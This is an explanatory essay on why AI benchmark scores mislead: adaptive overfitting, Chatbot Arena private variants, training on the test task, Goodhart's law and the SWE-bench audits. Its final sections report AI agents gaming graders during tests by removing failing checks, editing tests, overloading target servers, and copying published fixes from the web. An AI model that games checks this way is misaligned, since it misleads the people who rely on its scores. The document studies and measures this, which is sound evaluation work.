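Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in 2015 to let analysts consult the same test data many times. The analysts can see a training set, while the organiser keeps a second set from the same source hidden. For each candidate, the organiser:

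1. computes the average score on both sets;
2. checks whether the difference between them exceeds a threshold, to which it has added some random noise;
3. reports the training score if the difference is below the threshold;
4. otherwise reports the hidden-set score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget;
5. stops answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose the threshold is 3 points. If a candidate scores 82% on the training set and 81% on the hidden set, its developer is told 82% and learns only that the two sets roughly agree. If a candidate has memorised its training data and scores 97% and 80%, its developer is told a figure near 80%, which uses one unit of the budget. The use of noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for limiting how much any one record can affect a published result. If no single test item has much effect on the answers, a developer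 cannot fit a model to individual items. The organiser can answer very many queries this way, as long as few of them come from overfitted candidates.

Also in 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions that display the best score so far. The organiser fixes a step size, say 2 points, and scores each new entry on the hidden test set. If the entry beats the displayed score by more than the step, the organiser displays the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise, the display stays the same and the competitor sees nothing else.

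Against the attack with random answers, this display would most likely stay at 50% throughout. The attacker could not tell which sets had scored above 50%, so would have nothing to combine. A display that rises in steps of 2 points can change at most about 50 times, which limits how much competitors can learn from it, however many entries they submit. Blum and Hardt proved that for k entries on n test items, the worst-case error of the displayed score is of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, this is about 12 points for 1,000 entries on 10,000 items, and about 13 points for a million entries. The guarantee covers only the best score, and competitors get no credit for small improvements, even real ones.

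### Ten years of reuse on two image benchmarks

According to the worst-case theory, the standard image benchmarks should have stopped giving reliable scores long ago, because researchers tuned their models on the same test images for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They drew images from the original sources, and for ImageNet they used only photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals. They repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. They then ran existing models on the new sets, from methods that predate modern neural networks to the best then available.

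Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, roughly five years' worth of progress, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error into three parts. If $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ the distributions they come from, then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

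The first difference is the adaptivity gap, which is how much fitting to the old test made a model look better than it was. The second is any difference in difficulty between the two sources of images. The third is sampling error, which stays within about one point with 10,000 images.

One model's drop cannot separate the first two, but a comparison of many models can. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the old test, so if tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost more than earlier ones. On ImageNet, the best fit was

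$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

A model that was one point better on the old images was therefore 1.1 points better on the new ones for ImageNet, and 1.7 points better for CIFAR-10. The better models, which were mostly the later ones, lost less accuracy. The ranking also stayed almost the same. In the largest change near the top of the ImageNet ranking, the first-placed model fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but their accuracies on the new images were the same to one decimal place.

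Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Scores depended heavily on how they chose the images. Their main set matched the original on how often paid workers had picked each image as an example of its class, and average accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower than on the original. On a set of the images that workers had picked most often, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. All the new images came from the same pool and had correct labels.

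A simple model shows how harder images can lower every score and leave the order unchanged. Give each classifier a skill $s$, and let the difficulty of the images follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty in the way Recht and colleagues assume, the classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right),$$

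where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising μ lowers everyone's accuracy, but the more skilled classifier stays ahead. They present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

Years of tuning may have done so little damage because researchers had followed something like the Ladder without knowing it, building only on clear improvements. They may also have been choosing from a narrow range of models. The classifiers all learned from the same training images by similar methods, and the neural networks made many of the same mistakes on CIFAR-10. When models' errors are correlated, their scores differ less by chance, as in the example of the 20 agents. The experiments give no reason to prefer either explanation. They also can't rule out an adaptivity gap of the same size for every model, which would lower all the scores without changing the slope.

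### Why language models may differ

Neither explanation carries over easily to language models. ImageNet researchers shared a fixed training set, but language-model developers choose their own data, and a low score on a benchmark can influence what they add. They may also prepare for the test to very different degrees, which is one of the conditions under which Koyejo says the ImageNet result does not offer reassurance. The Ladder works only if an organiser controls every run, but a developer with a copy of a public benchmark can test every version of a model during training, look up which items it failed, and never disclose the number of runs.

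Language-model benchmarks are often smaller, too. The original ImageNet test used 50,000 images, so a model with 70% accuracy had a standard error of only 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points for 500 tasks. The models that Recht and colleagues list as examples ranged from 35% to 83% on ImageNet, so an error of a point or two could hardly change their order. Leading language models, however, are often nearly tied. Koyejo cites a 2026 study in which Akhtar and colleagues found that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the most advanced models. When scores are this close, a small selection effect can decide which model comes first.

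This is a reason for doubt, but it does not prove that adaptive overfitting is common among language models. Outsiders usually cannot count a laboratory's attempts, although one public leaderboard contained traces of them.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, lets visitors submit a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model has a strength π and

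$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

On the leaderboard's scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 11 points to winning 51.6%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous models in them to their makers. They found 27 private variants that Meta had tested in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Providers could see the results, release the best variant and leave the other scores unpublished.

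To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operator. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated submitting more variants, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

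LMArena, the operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit variants. It also said that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

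The operator is right that a 17-point gap between the copies is unremarkable, since each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. But the objection does not answer the complaint, because a provider that can submit the same model twice and keep the higher score still gains about 6 points on average from margins of that size. Each variant on Chatbot Arena also collects its own votes, so the errors in the variants' scores are closer to independent than they would be on a fixed set of tasks.

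Its estimate of 11 points is also a plausible size for the effect of luck alone. According to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the ranking for 12 to 18 October, models with between 4,000 and 6,300 votes had margins of error of 8 or 9 points. Scaled to 3,000 votes, those margins imply that the best of 50 equal variants would score about 12 or 13 points too high. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences in how much users liked the variants. LMArena regards finding a variant that users like more as a proper use of its leaderboard, and it has a good case.

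An 11-point excess still matters, because second and tenth place in the same October ranking were only 13 points apart. An extra 11 points would have lifted the tenth-placed model to third. New votes also remove the excess more slowly than the reply suggests if the operator keeps the old ones. After 3,000 more votes, half of the excess would remain in the combined score.

Private testing brought a second advantage, because providers receive the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 recurred word for word in January 2025. They then trained three versions of a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from the leaderboard, these versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against a fixed rival. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, fell slightly. LMArena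 objected that Arena-Hard relies on an AI judge and so is weak evidence of how humans would vote. The size of the benefit on the live leaderboard is therefore unknown.

Both sides have a commercial interest in the leaderboard. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on it, and the operator has since begun selling evaluations to AI laboratories, as LMArena (2026) announced when it raised $150 million.

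### The leaderboard's rules in October 2026

Singh and colleagues asked the operator, now called Arena, to publish every private score permanently and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time. Arena has done neither. Its rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allow providers to test several anonymous variants before release if the system has capacity. Arena shares the results privately, and a provider can withdraw a variant during testing.

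Arena has changed its labelling. Since 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, a model that was tested anonymously is tagged "preliminary" until it has collected enough new votes after its release. In its reply to the paper, LMArena had planned such a label only for models with more than 10 variants tested in parallel, and had promised 2,000 new votes. The current rule applies to any number of variants but does not specify how many votes are enough. It also does not commit Arena to discarding the votes from before the release or disclosing how many variants the provider tried.

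Arena now also shows the range of ranks each model could hold given the confidence intervals. Readers can use this range to spot near-ties, but an ordinary interval is calculated as if the provider made only one attempt, so it doesn't correct for picking the best of 27.

Comparing candidates has become much faster. Arena has trained a model that predicts human votes and can produce a ranking in under an hour. Arena suggests using this predictor to shortlist candidates from a large pool. A developer who did so would be selecting partly for the predictor's mistakes, and this effect would be stronger with a larger pool. Human votes collected later on the chosen model would not share that bias unless people make the same mistakes as the predictor.

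## Training that targets the benchmark

When a developer picks the best of 20 finished agents to release, the choice doesn't change what any of them has learned. Training, however, can teach a model the answers to a test, the format of its questions or the quirks of its scoring. Absorption, in which a benchmark becomes part of what developers train for, tends to go through four stages, each of which undermines a different conclusion drawn from the score.

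### From leaked items to product goals

Contamination is usually the first problem, and it often happens by accident when a developer gathers text and code from the web that includes the benchmark's items or answers. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, also describes less direct routes. Someone may paraphrase the items, which defeats filters that look for matching text, or build a new dataset from the benchmark without copying any item exactly. The model can then recall particular answers, so its score no longer supports conclusions about new items of the same kind. If an agent can solve 60% of bug reports without having seen the fixes, and has memorised the fixes for a random half of the benchmark, it will score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%.

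Developers also buy or generate tasks that resemble the benchmark's and train on them, which is known as training on the test task. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a careful version, with 1,535 training tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line, as agents do in the benchmark Terminal-Bench. The researchers compared every training task with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. They looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning in different words.

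Such a check helps rule out memorised answers, but the training tasks can still be the same kind as the test tasks. Training on them gives the model real skill at that kind of task, but makes its score weaker evidence of how well it does other work and of how it compares with a model whose developer bought fewer such tasks.

Reinforcement learning can also train a model on the benchmark's scoring rule. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer can copy the format of SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug reports from open-source projects, by giving the model a repository and a bug report, running hidden tests on its change and rewarding a pass. The model should get better at fixing bugs, but it may also learn what such tests usually check and what they leave out. A pass is then weaker evidence that a maintainer would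 accept the change.

By the last stage, the score has become a product goal. A team that has promised 85% for its next release will buy data, assign engineers and choose between designs with that number in mind. These choices can fit the model to the benchmark even if nobody deliberately adds benchmark-like material. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) points out that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training data through extensive trials on benchmarks. Abilities that no benchmark covers get what is left of the budget, so a high score is poor evidence that the model is good in general.

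Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, combine most of these effects in one formula. In their model, an item's power to tell leading models apart is

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)(1 - z),$$

where θ is the item's difficulty, $c$ is the ability of the best models, and φ is largest when the two match. The exposure $z$ runs from 0 to 1, and covers leaked items, published near-copies and optimisation for the benchmark's format or scoring rule. An item with an exposure of 0.5 has half the power it would otherwise have. An old benchmark therefore loses value in two ways, as models outgrow its items and as developers get to know them. But a single $z$ obscures a practical difference, because replacing the items deals with memorised answers and does nothing about a model that has learned the format.

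### Goodhart's law and its variants

Absorption is a case of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can break its statistical link with the goal it stands for.

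Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure is the goal plus a random error, because picking high values of the measure also picks large errors. This happens with any imperfect measure. Among the 20 coding agents, for example, about half of the winner's lead over the average was luck.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the harm done by noise depends on its distribution. With normally distributed errors, choosing higher scorers still yields better systems, but the improvement is smaller than the scores suggest. If very large errors are much more common than very large differences in the goal, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scorers. A benchmark could come close to this if, out of 200 candidates, most had scores within a few points of their true success rates but four had trained on leaked answers and scored 30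 points too high. The top scorer would almost certainly be one of those four, and it would be little better than a candidate picked at random.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds over the usual range no longer holds at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. On a coding benchmark, a rise from 30% to 50% may well reflect better bug-fixing, but if most of the tasks still unsolved at 80% have faulty tests, a further rise may not.

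In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure by acting on a factor that does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a model trained to predict human ratings may learn to rate longer answers higher. Training another model for high predicted ratings then produces longer answers that are no better. The same could happen on any benchmark where a model judges the answers. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a milder case, in which a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills and their scores on one test become a poorer guide to their scores on another.

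Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. The standard example, which may not be true, is that British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, an organisation may publish a benchmark to find out which models are best, while developers want a score that helps them sell their models. Whether an effect is causal or adversarial can depend on who is using the measure. If a developer trains on the test task and then misjudges its own progress, its problem is causal, but a buyer who relies on the same score has an adversarial problem.

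*EvalSafetyGap* warns against identifying a variant from symptoms alone. When a benchmark score stops predicting user satisfaction, any of the four variants could be the cause, and their remedies differ. Adding test items, for example, reduces noise but doesn't change a developer's incentives.

### Training every model on the same material

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much training on the test task distorts comparisons. They took 56 base models, which are models before any training as a chat assistant, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The tests were MMLU, which is multiple choice, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared models from before and after November 2023, about the time when developers began to describe practices such as adding question-and-answer material to early training. Larger training runs raise scores anyway, so the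 researchers fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon.$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in training, $c_e$ is the point at which scores start to rise above the chance level $r$, and ε is noise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

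They then trained all 56 models on the same material before testing them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved greatly, some of them from guessing level, while the newer ones gained comparatively little. Afterwards the difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant on either test.

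To check this explanation, the researchers trained copies of the older models on the task material. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When the researchers trained both groups further on the same material, the gap disappeared again.

Changing the format of the questions helped to separate training on the test task from contamination. Evaluators normally score ARC, a test of school science, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by checking which complete answer the model gives the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. The newer models had no significant lead in that format, but when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Leaked MMLU questions cannot explain a lead on other tests. The lead on MMLU also disappeared when the researchers scored it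 without the list of options. The newer models were mostly better at multiple choice, and did not necessarily know more.

Equal preparation also changed which models looked best. Qwen 1.5, whose developers had put instruction data into its early training, at first looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia. After the adjustment, none of the three families did better than expected for its computation. Models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, with a maximum of 21, and an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, with a maximum of 16. The apparent progress in accuracy per unit of computation since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its original size. ImageNet rankings stayed largely the same when researchers replaced the test images, but those classifiers had all trained on the same data.

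The adjustment also makes scores easier to forecast. Small models score at chance on MMLU, and scores then rise sharply at about 10²² training operations, which can look like a new ability appearing without warning. After the older models had trained on 64,000 task examples, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, and training computation explained 95% of the variation in accuracy instead of 63%. The rise had seemed surprising partly because small models were unfamiliar with the task.

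The method requires a lot of extra training before differences disappear, and suitable training material may be expensive or secret. The evaluator must also be able to train each model, which is often impossible when the developer offers it only through its own servers. The 56 models are small and old by current standards, although 36 chat models and five further benchmarks gave similar results.

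Adjusted scores show how models compare after the same preparation, which is useful to someone choosing a base model to train further. A company that will use a model as is still needs the unadjusted score.

### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent is given the issue and the code from before the fix, and passes if its change satisfies the maintainers' hidden tests without breaking anything else. Many tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers routinely reported Verified scores when they released models. In the six months before February 2026 the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

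OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. For example, one description covers a single problem, but the tests cover three that the maintainers had fixed together. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

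The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and the audit did not examine the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Because the audit started from failures, it was unlikely to find tests so lax that they accept wrong fixes.

OpenAI first noticed signs of exposure in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the web framework, added this parameter in about version 4.1. A programmer who follows Django closely might remember that too, but it would not help with a company's private code.

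To look for exposure more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 could see the official fix and had 15 turns to draw out details. Other models judged the answers and checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced specific details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only one task's identification number, returned parts of the description and fix word for word. These examples are hard to explain without exposure in training. But OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall or how many points this added to its score.

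Exposure usually raises a model's score above its real ability, because the model can reproduce a memorised fix, while defective tests usually lower the score by rejecting good fixes. For a buyer, an inflated score is the greater danger. An understated score could be worse when OpenAI uses coding results under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities.

The two faults also interact, because a model trained on the original fix can reproduce the hidden details that an unfair test requires. This matters most for scores near the top of the scale. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified on the independent leaderboard vals.ai. If that run covered all 500 tasks, the model failed only 25, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI found faulty. It may have reproduced the fixes from its training data or worked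 out the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from the data company Scale AI. OpenAI had found some exposure there too, but less often, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents then investigated. A researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review by five engineers per task judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

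This second audit reported faults in tests and prompts but no new evidence of exposure. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that incomplete fixes passed. Some prompts left out requirements or misled the model.

A model can pass a broken task. The top model's score of 80.3% is 587 tasks, but the benchmark has only 531 sound tasks by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. The model therefore passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second. Lax tests could account for about 30 of the 56 or 69 of the 105. The rest must have overly strict tests or faulty prompts, and as with the 95% score, the passes alone do not show how the model managed them.

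OpenAI also competes on these benchmarks, and it discredited a test on which its rival Anthropic had claimed a large lead. The 80.3% matches the score Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5, using its own harness (the software that supplies a model with prompts and tools). Anthropic reported 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a score that Tech Jacks Solutions says no independent source has confirmed. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the retraction came as OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

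The findings could still be right despite the conflict of interest, and anyone can check them by opening the test files to see whether they require a function that the description never mentions. OpenAI had also built SWE-bench Verified, and in its February audit it named its own models among those with exposure. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels that benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The conflict of interest matters more for OpenAI's choices about which benchmark to audit, when to publish and what to recommend next. An independent count of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro would help settle how much it mattered there.

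### Specialising without a leak

A benchmark with sound tests and no leaked items can still steer developers away from what users need. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies this as a game in which an evaluator publishes a set of tasks, a developer trains the model that will score highest on them, and society benefits from the model's performance on everything people use it for. The score can be the model's true success rate on each kind of task, so memorising test items does not affect it.

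A simplified version with two skills shows the problem. The developer has a fixed budget and can reach any levels $x$ and $y$ with $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, so more of one skill means less of the other. Users need both equally, and the model's value to them is $(x + y)/2$. Users do best when both skills are about 0.71, which gives a value of about 0.71. If the published benchmark tests only the first skill, the developer will choose $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, and the value falls to 0.5. The benchmark score of 1 is accurate, and testing the model on new items of the same kind would give the same score, however many were used.

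Truong and colleagues prove that when a fixed, published set of tasks leaves something out, there are some real-world needs for which the developer's best response to that set is not the best outcome for society. They prove this by adding an unlisted task at which a different model excels and making it important enough to outweigh the others. The proof therefore shows that specialisation can do harm, but not that it always does. For instance, a developer that cared only about a coding benchmark might do lawyers little harm if training on code also improved the model's legal reasoning.

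Publishing more tasks does not help if they all test the same skills. Truong and colleagues simulated this with eight skills estimated from 48 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The evaluator knew of tasks for only four of the skills, and the developer neglected the other four however many tasks the evaluator published. Drawing tasks at random from a private list did better, because the developer then had a reason to prepare for anything it thought might come up. The simulated developers were perfectly strategic. Real developers also face customer complaints, and their engineers cannot control so precisely which skills improve, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

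### When preparing for the test is learning the job

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to training at altitude. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train. Preparing for a benchmark can likewise be good preparation for other tasks.

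In their study, the newer models' lead on MMLU came largely from skill at multiple choice, which few users need. The lead on GSM8K is harder to dismiss, because a model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may have become better at school mathematics. The older models could catch up with some extra training, so the skill took little training to acquire, but it could still be real.

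For a coding agent, practising on thousands of bug reports is close to learning the job. A gain from such practice is real for a particular use if these conditions hold:

1. It appears on new tasks that nobody could have included in the training data.
2. It survives changes of format that leave the required ability the same.
3. The scoring rewards what users want, so that a change that passes is one a maintainer would accept.
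4. The agent has not become worse at other things the job requires.

Checking the first condition requires comparing the gain from training on the old tasks with the gain on new ones. In an invented example, training on bug reports raises an agent's score from 60% to 80% on a public benchmark of 500 tasks. The developer then tests the versions from before and after that training on 500 bug reports that users filed later in the same projects, and they score 52% and 62%. The gain was 20 points on the old tasks and 10 on the new ones, so about half of the improvement carried over. Comparing only the trained version's scores, 80% and 62%, would suggest that 18 points were false, but the earlier version also scored 8 points lower on the new tasks, which may just be harder, as the new ImageNet photographs were.

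Even that estimate is rough. If the errors in all four scores are independent, the 10-point difference between the gains has a standard error of about 4.2 points and a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 18. Outsiders seldom have the version from before the training and may have to compare against an older release instead.

New items and altered items expose different kinds of false gain. Removing the list of options exposed the newer models' false gain on MMLU, but fresh multiple-choice questions would not have, because the models really were better at multiple choice.

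| What the model gained | New items, same format | Same questions, new format | The buyer's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Lost | May remain | Lost |
| Skill with the format | Remains | Lost | Lost, unless the work has that format |
| Habits that suit the scoring | Remains | Remains if the scoring is unchanged | Mostly lost |
| Skill at the tested kind of task | Remains | Remains | Depends on how similar the work is |
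| Broad ability | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Changing the format of a question may not reveal that a model has memorised the answer, because the model can still recognise the question. Changing the facts in the question, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem, is a better check because the memorised answer is then wrong.

Newer benchmarks offer a looser check of the same kind. In July, the data company Snorkel AI (2026) published results for its Senior SWE-Bench, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 30.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 29.5%. Anthropic had reported a wider lead for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, 69.2% to 58.6%. This drop in the lead from about 11 points to 1 would be expected if Opus 4.8 had specialised more than GPT-5.5 in tasks like those of SWE-bench Pro. But Snorkel AI's different tasks and grading standard, or Anthropic's use of its own harness, could also explain the change. Separating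 the explanations would require running both models on both benchmarks with the same harness.

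## Gaining score during the test without doing the task

New items and formats can show how much of a score came from preparing for the benchmark, but they don't stop an agent from improperly raising its score during the test. A model that can only write text has to answer from what it learned in training, but an agent with tools can search the web, read files and run code, any of which may lead it to the answer or to the program that marks its work.

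### Finding the answer or fooling the grader

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, divided such cases into two categories. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that improperly reveals the solution. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automated scoring to get a high score without doing the intended task. They call both "cheating" without implying anything about the model's motives. CAISI's *Background* explains that an unintended solution spoils the measurement whether or not the model broke a stated rule.

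Solution contamination during a test occurs when an agent finds the answer online or in a file that the evaluator left accessible. Unlike contamination of the training data, it can affect items written after the model was trained. CAISI once discovered that agents had found the answer to a task in one of CAISI's own configuration files.

CAISI searched the records of its past evaluations for both categories. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several AI models read each transcript alongside the intended solution and rated their confidence that the agent had cheated. People then checked every reported case in which cheating had led to a pass. This process may have missed some cheating, so the rates are lower bounds.

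| Benchmark | What agents did | Category | Share of runs that passed this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code, which contained the fix | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed a failing check, or wrote code that suited only the test cases | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
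| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (attacks on known software flaws) | Overloaded the target server instead of exploiting the flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These averages hide differences between models. CAISI found grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified in only one of five models. That model, OpenAI's o4-mini, passed 5 of 498 tasks by gaming the grader, which raised its score by one percentage point. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks.

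Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and some guessed in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which did not raise their scores because the scoring system restores the original tests before marking.

### Blocking access to published fixes

CAISI's low rates come from models that are now more than a year old. Jain reports a far larger effect for Claude Opus 4.8 in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Jain's company, Cursor, sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5.

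Cursor ran Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro. A second AI agent then read each transcript, without knowing whether the run had passed, and judged whether the model had looked up the known fix. In 57% of the runs, the model had found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the copy of the project's history supplied with the task. The model had looked up the fix in 63% of the runs that passed.

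Cursor then repeated the test with the project's history removed until scoring and the network blocked except for a list of sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. Because Cursor made both changes together, the drop can't be attributed to internet access alone. Opus 4.8's restricted score is closer to Anthropic's own figure of 69.2%.

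The drop is much smaller than the number of lookups might suggest. If Cursor had left the network open and counted every lookup as a failure, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32%. It scored 73% when it could not look up the fixes, so it must have solved at least about half of the tasks for which it had previously copied the answer, even if it also solved every task it had previously failed.

Restricting access also changed how the models compared. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark with several programming languages, Cursor reports these scores:

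| Model (effort setting) | Open access | Restricted access | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access but by 6.0 with restricted access, so about 60% of the apparent progress between the two versions disappeared. Under the restriction, Composer 2.5 also went from just ahead of GPT-5.5 to almost three points behind.

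The restrictions could also have lowered scores by blocking legitimate help, such as documentation. Opus 4.6's score barely fell, which suggests that this effect was small, although a newer model may make better use of documentation. Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompts, and that telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to cheat. Cursor has a commercial interest in the result because it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, but the results are least flattering to its own model. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from the task files, so the updated files should lead to less copying from that source.

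Blocking internet access makes a test less like deployment when the deployed agent will have that access. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, because agents in those tests used the internet mostly to install packages, which the evaluator can do in advance. Its hacking tests still allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites, because human experts also consult reference material.

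### An audit of ten agent benchmarks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, studied how much an agent could gain if it only exploited the benchmark, whereas Cursor and CAISI studied what agents did. The researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, built an auditing system called BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to look for weaknesses in a benchmark's software and build a program to exploit them. The program had to follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model under test.

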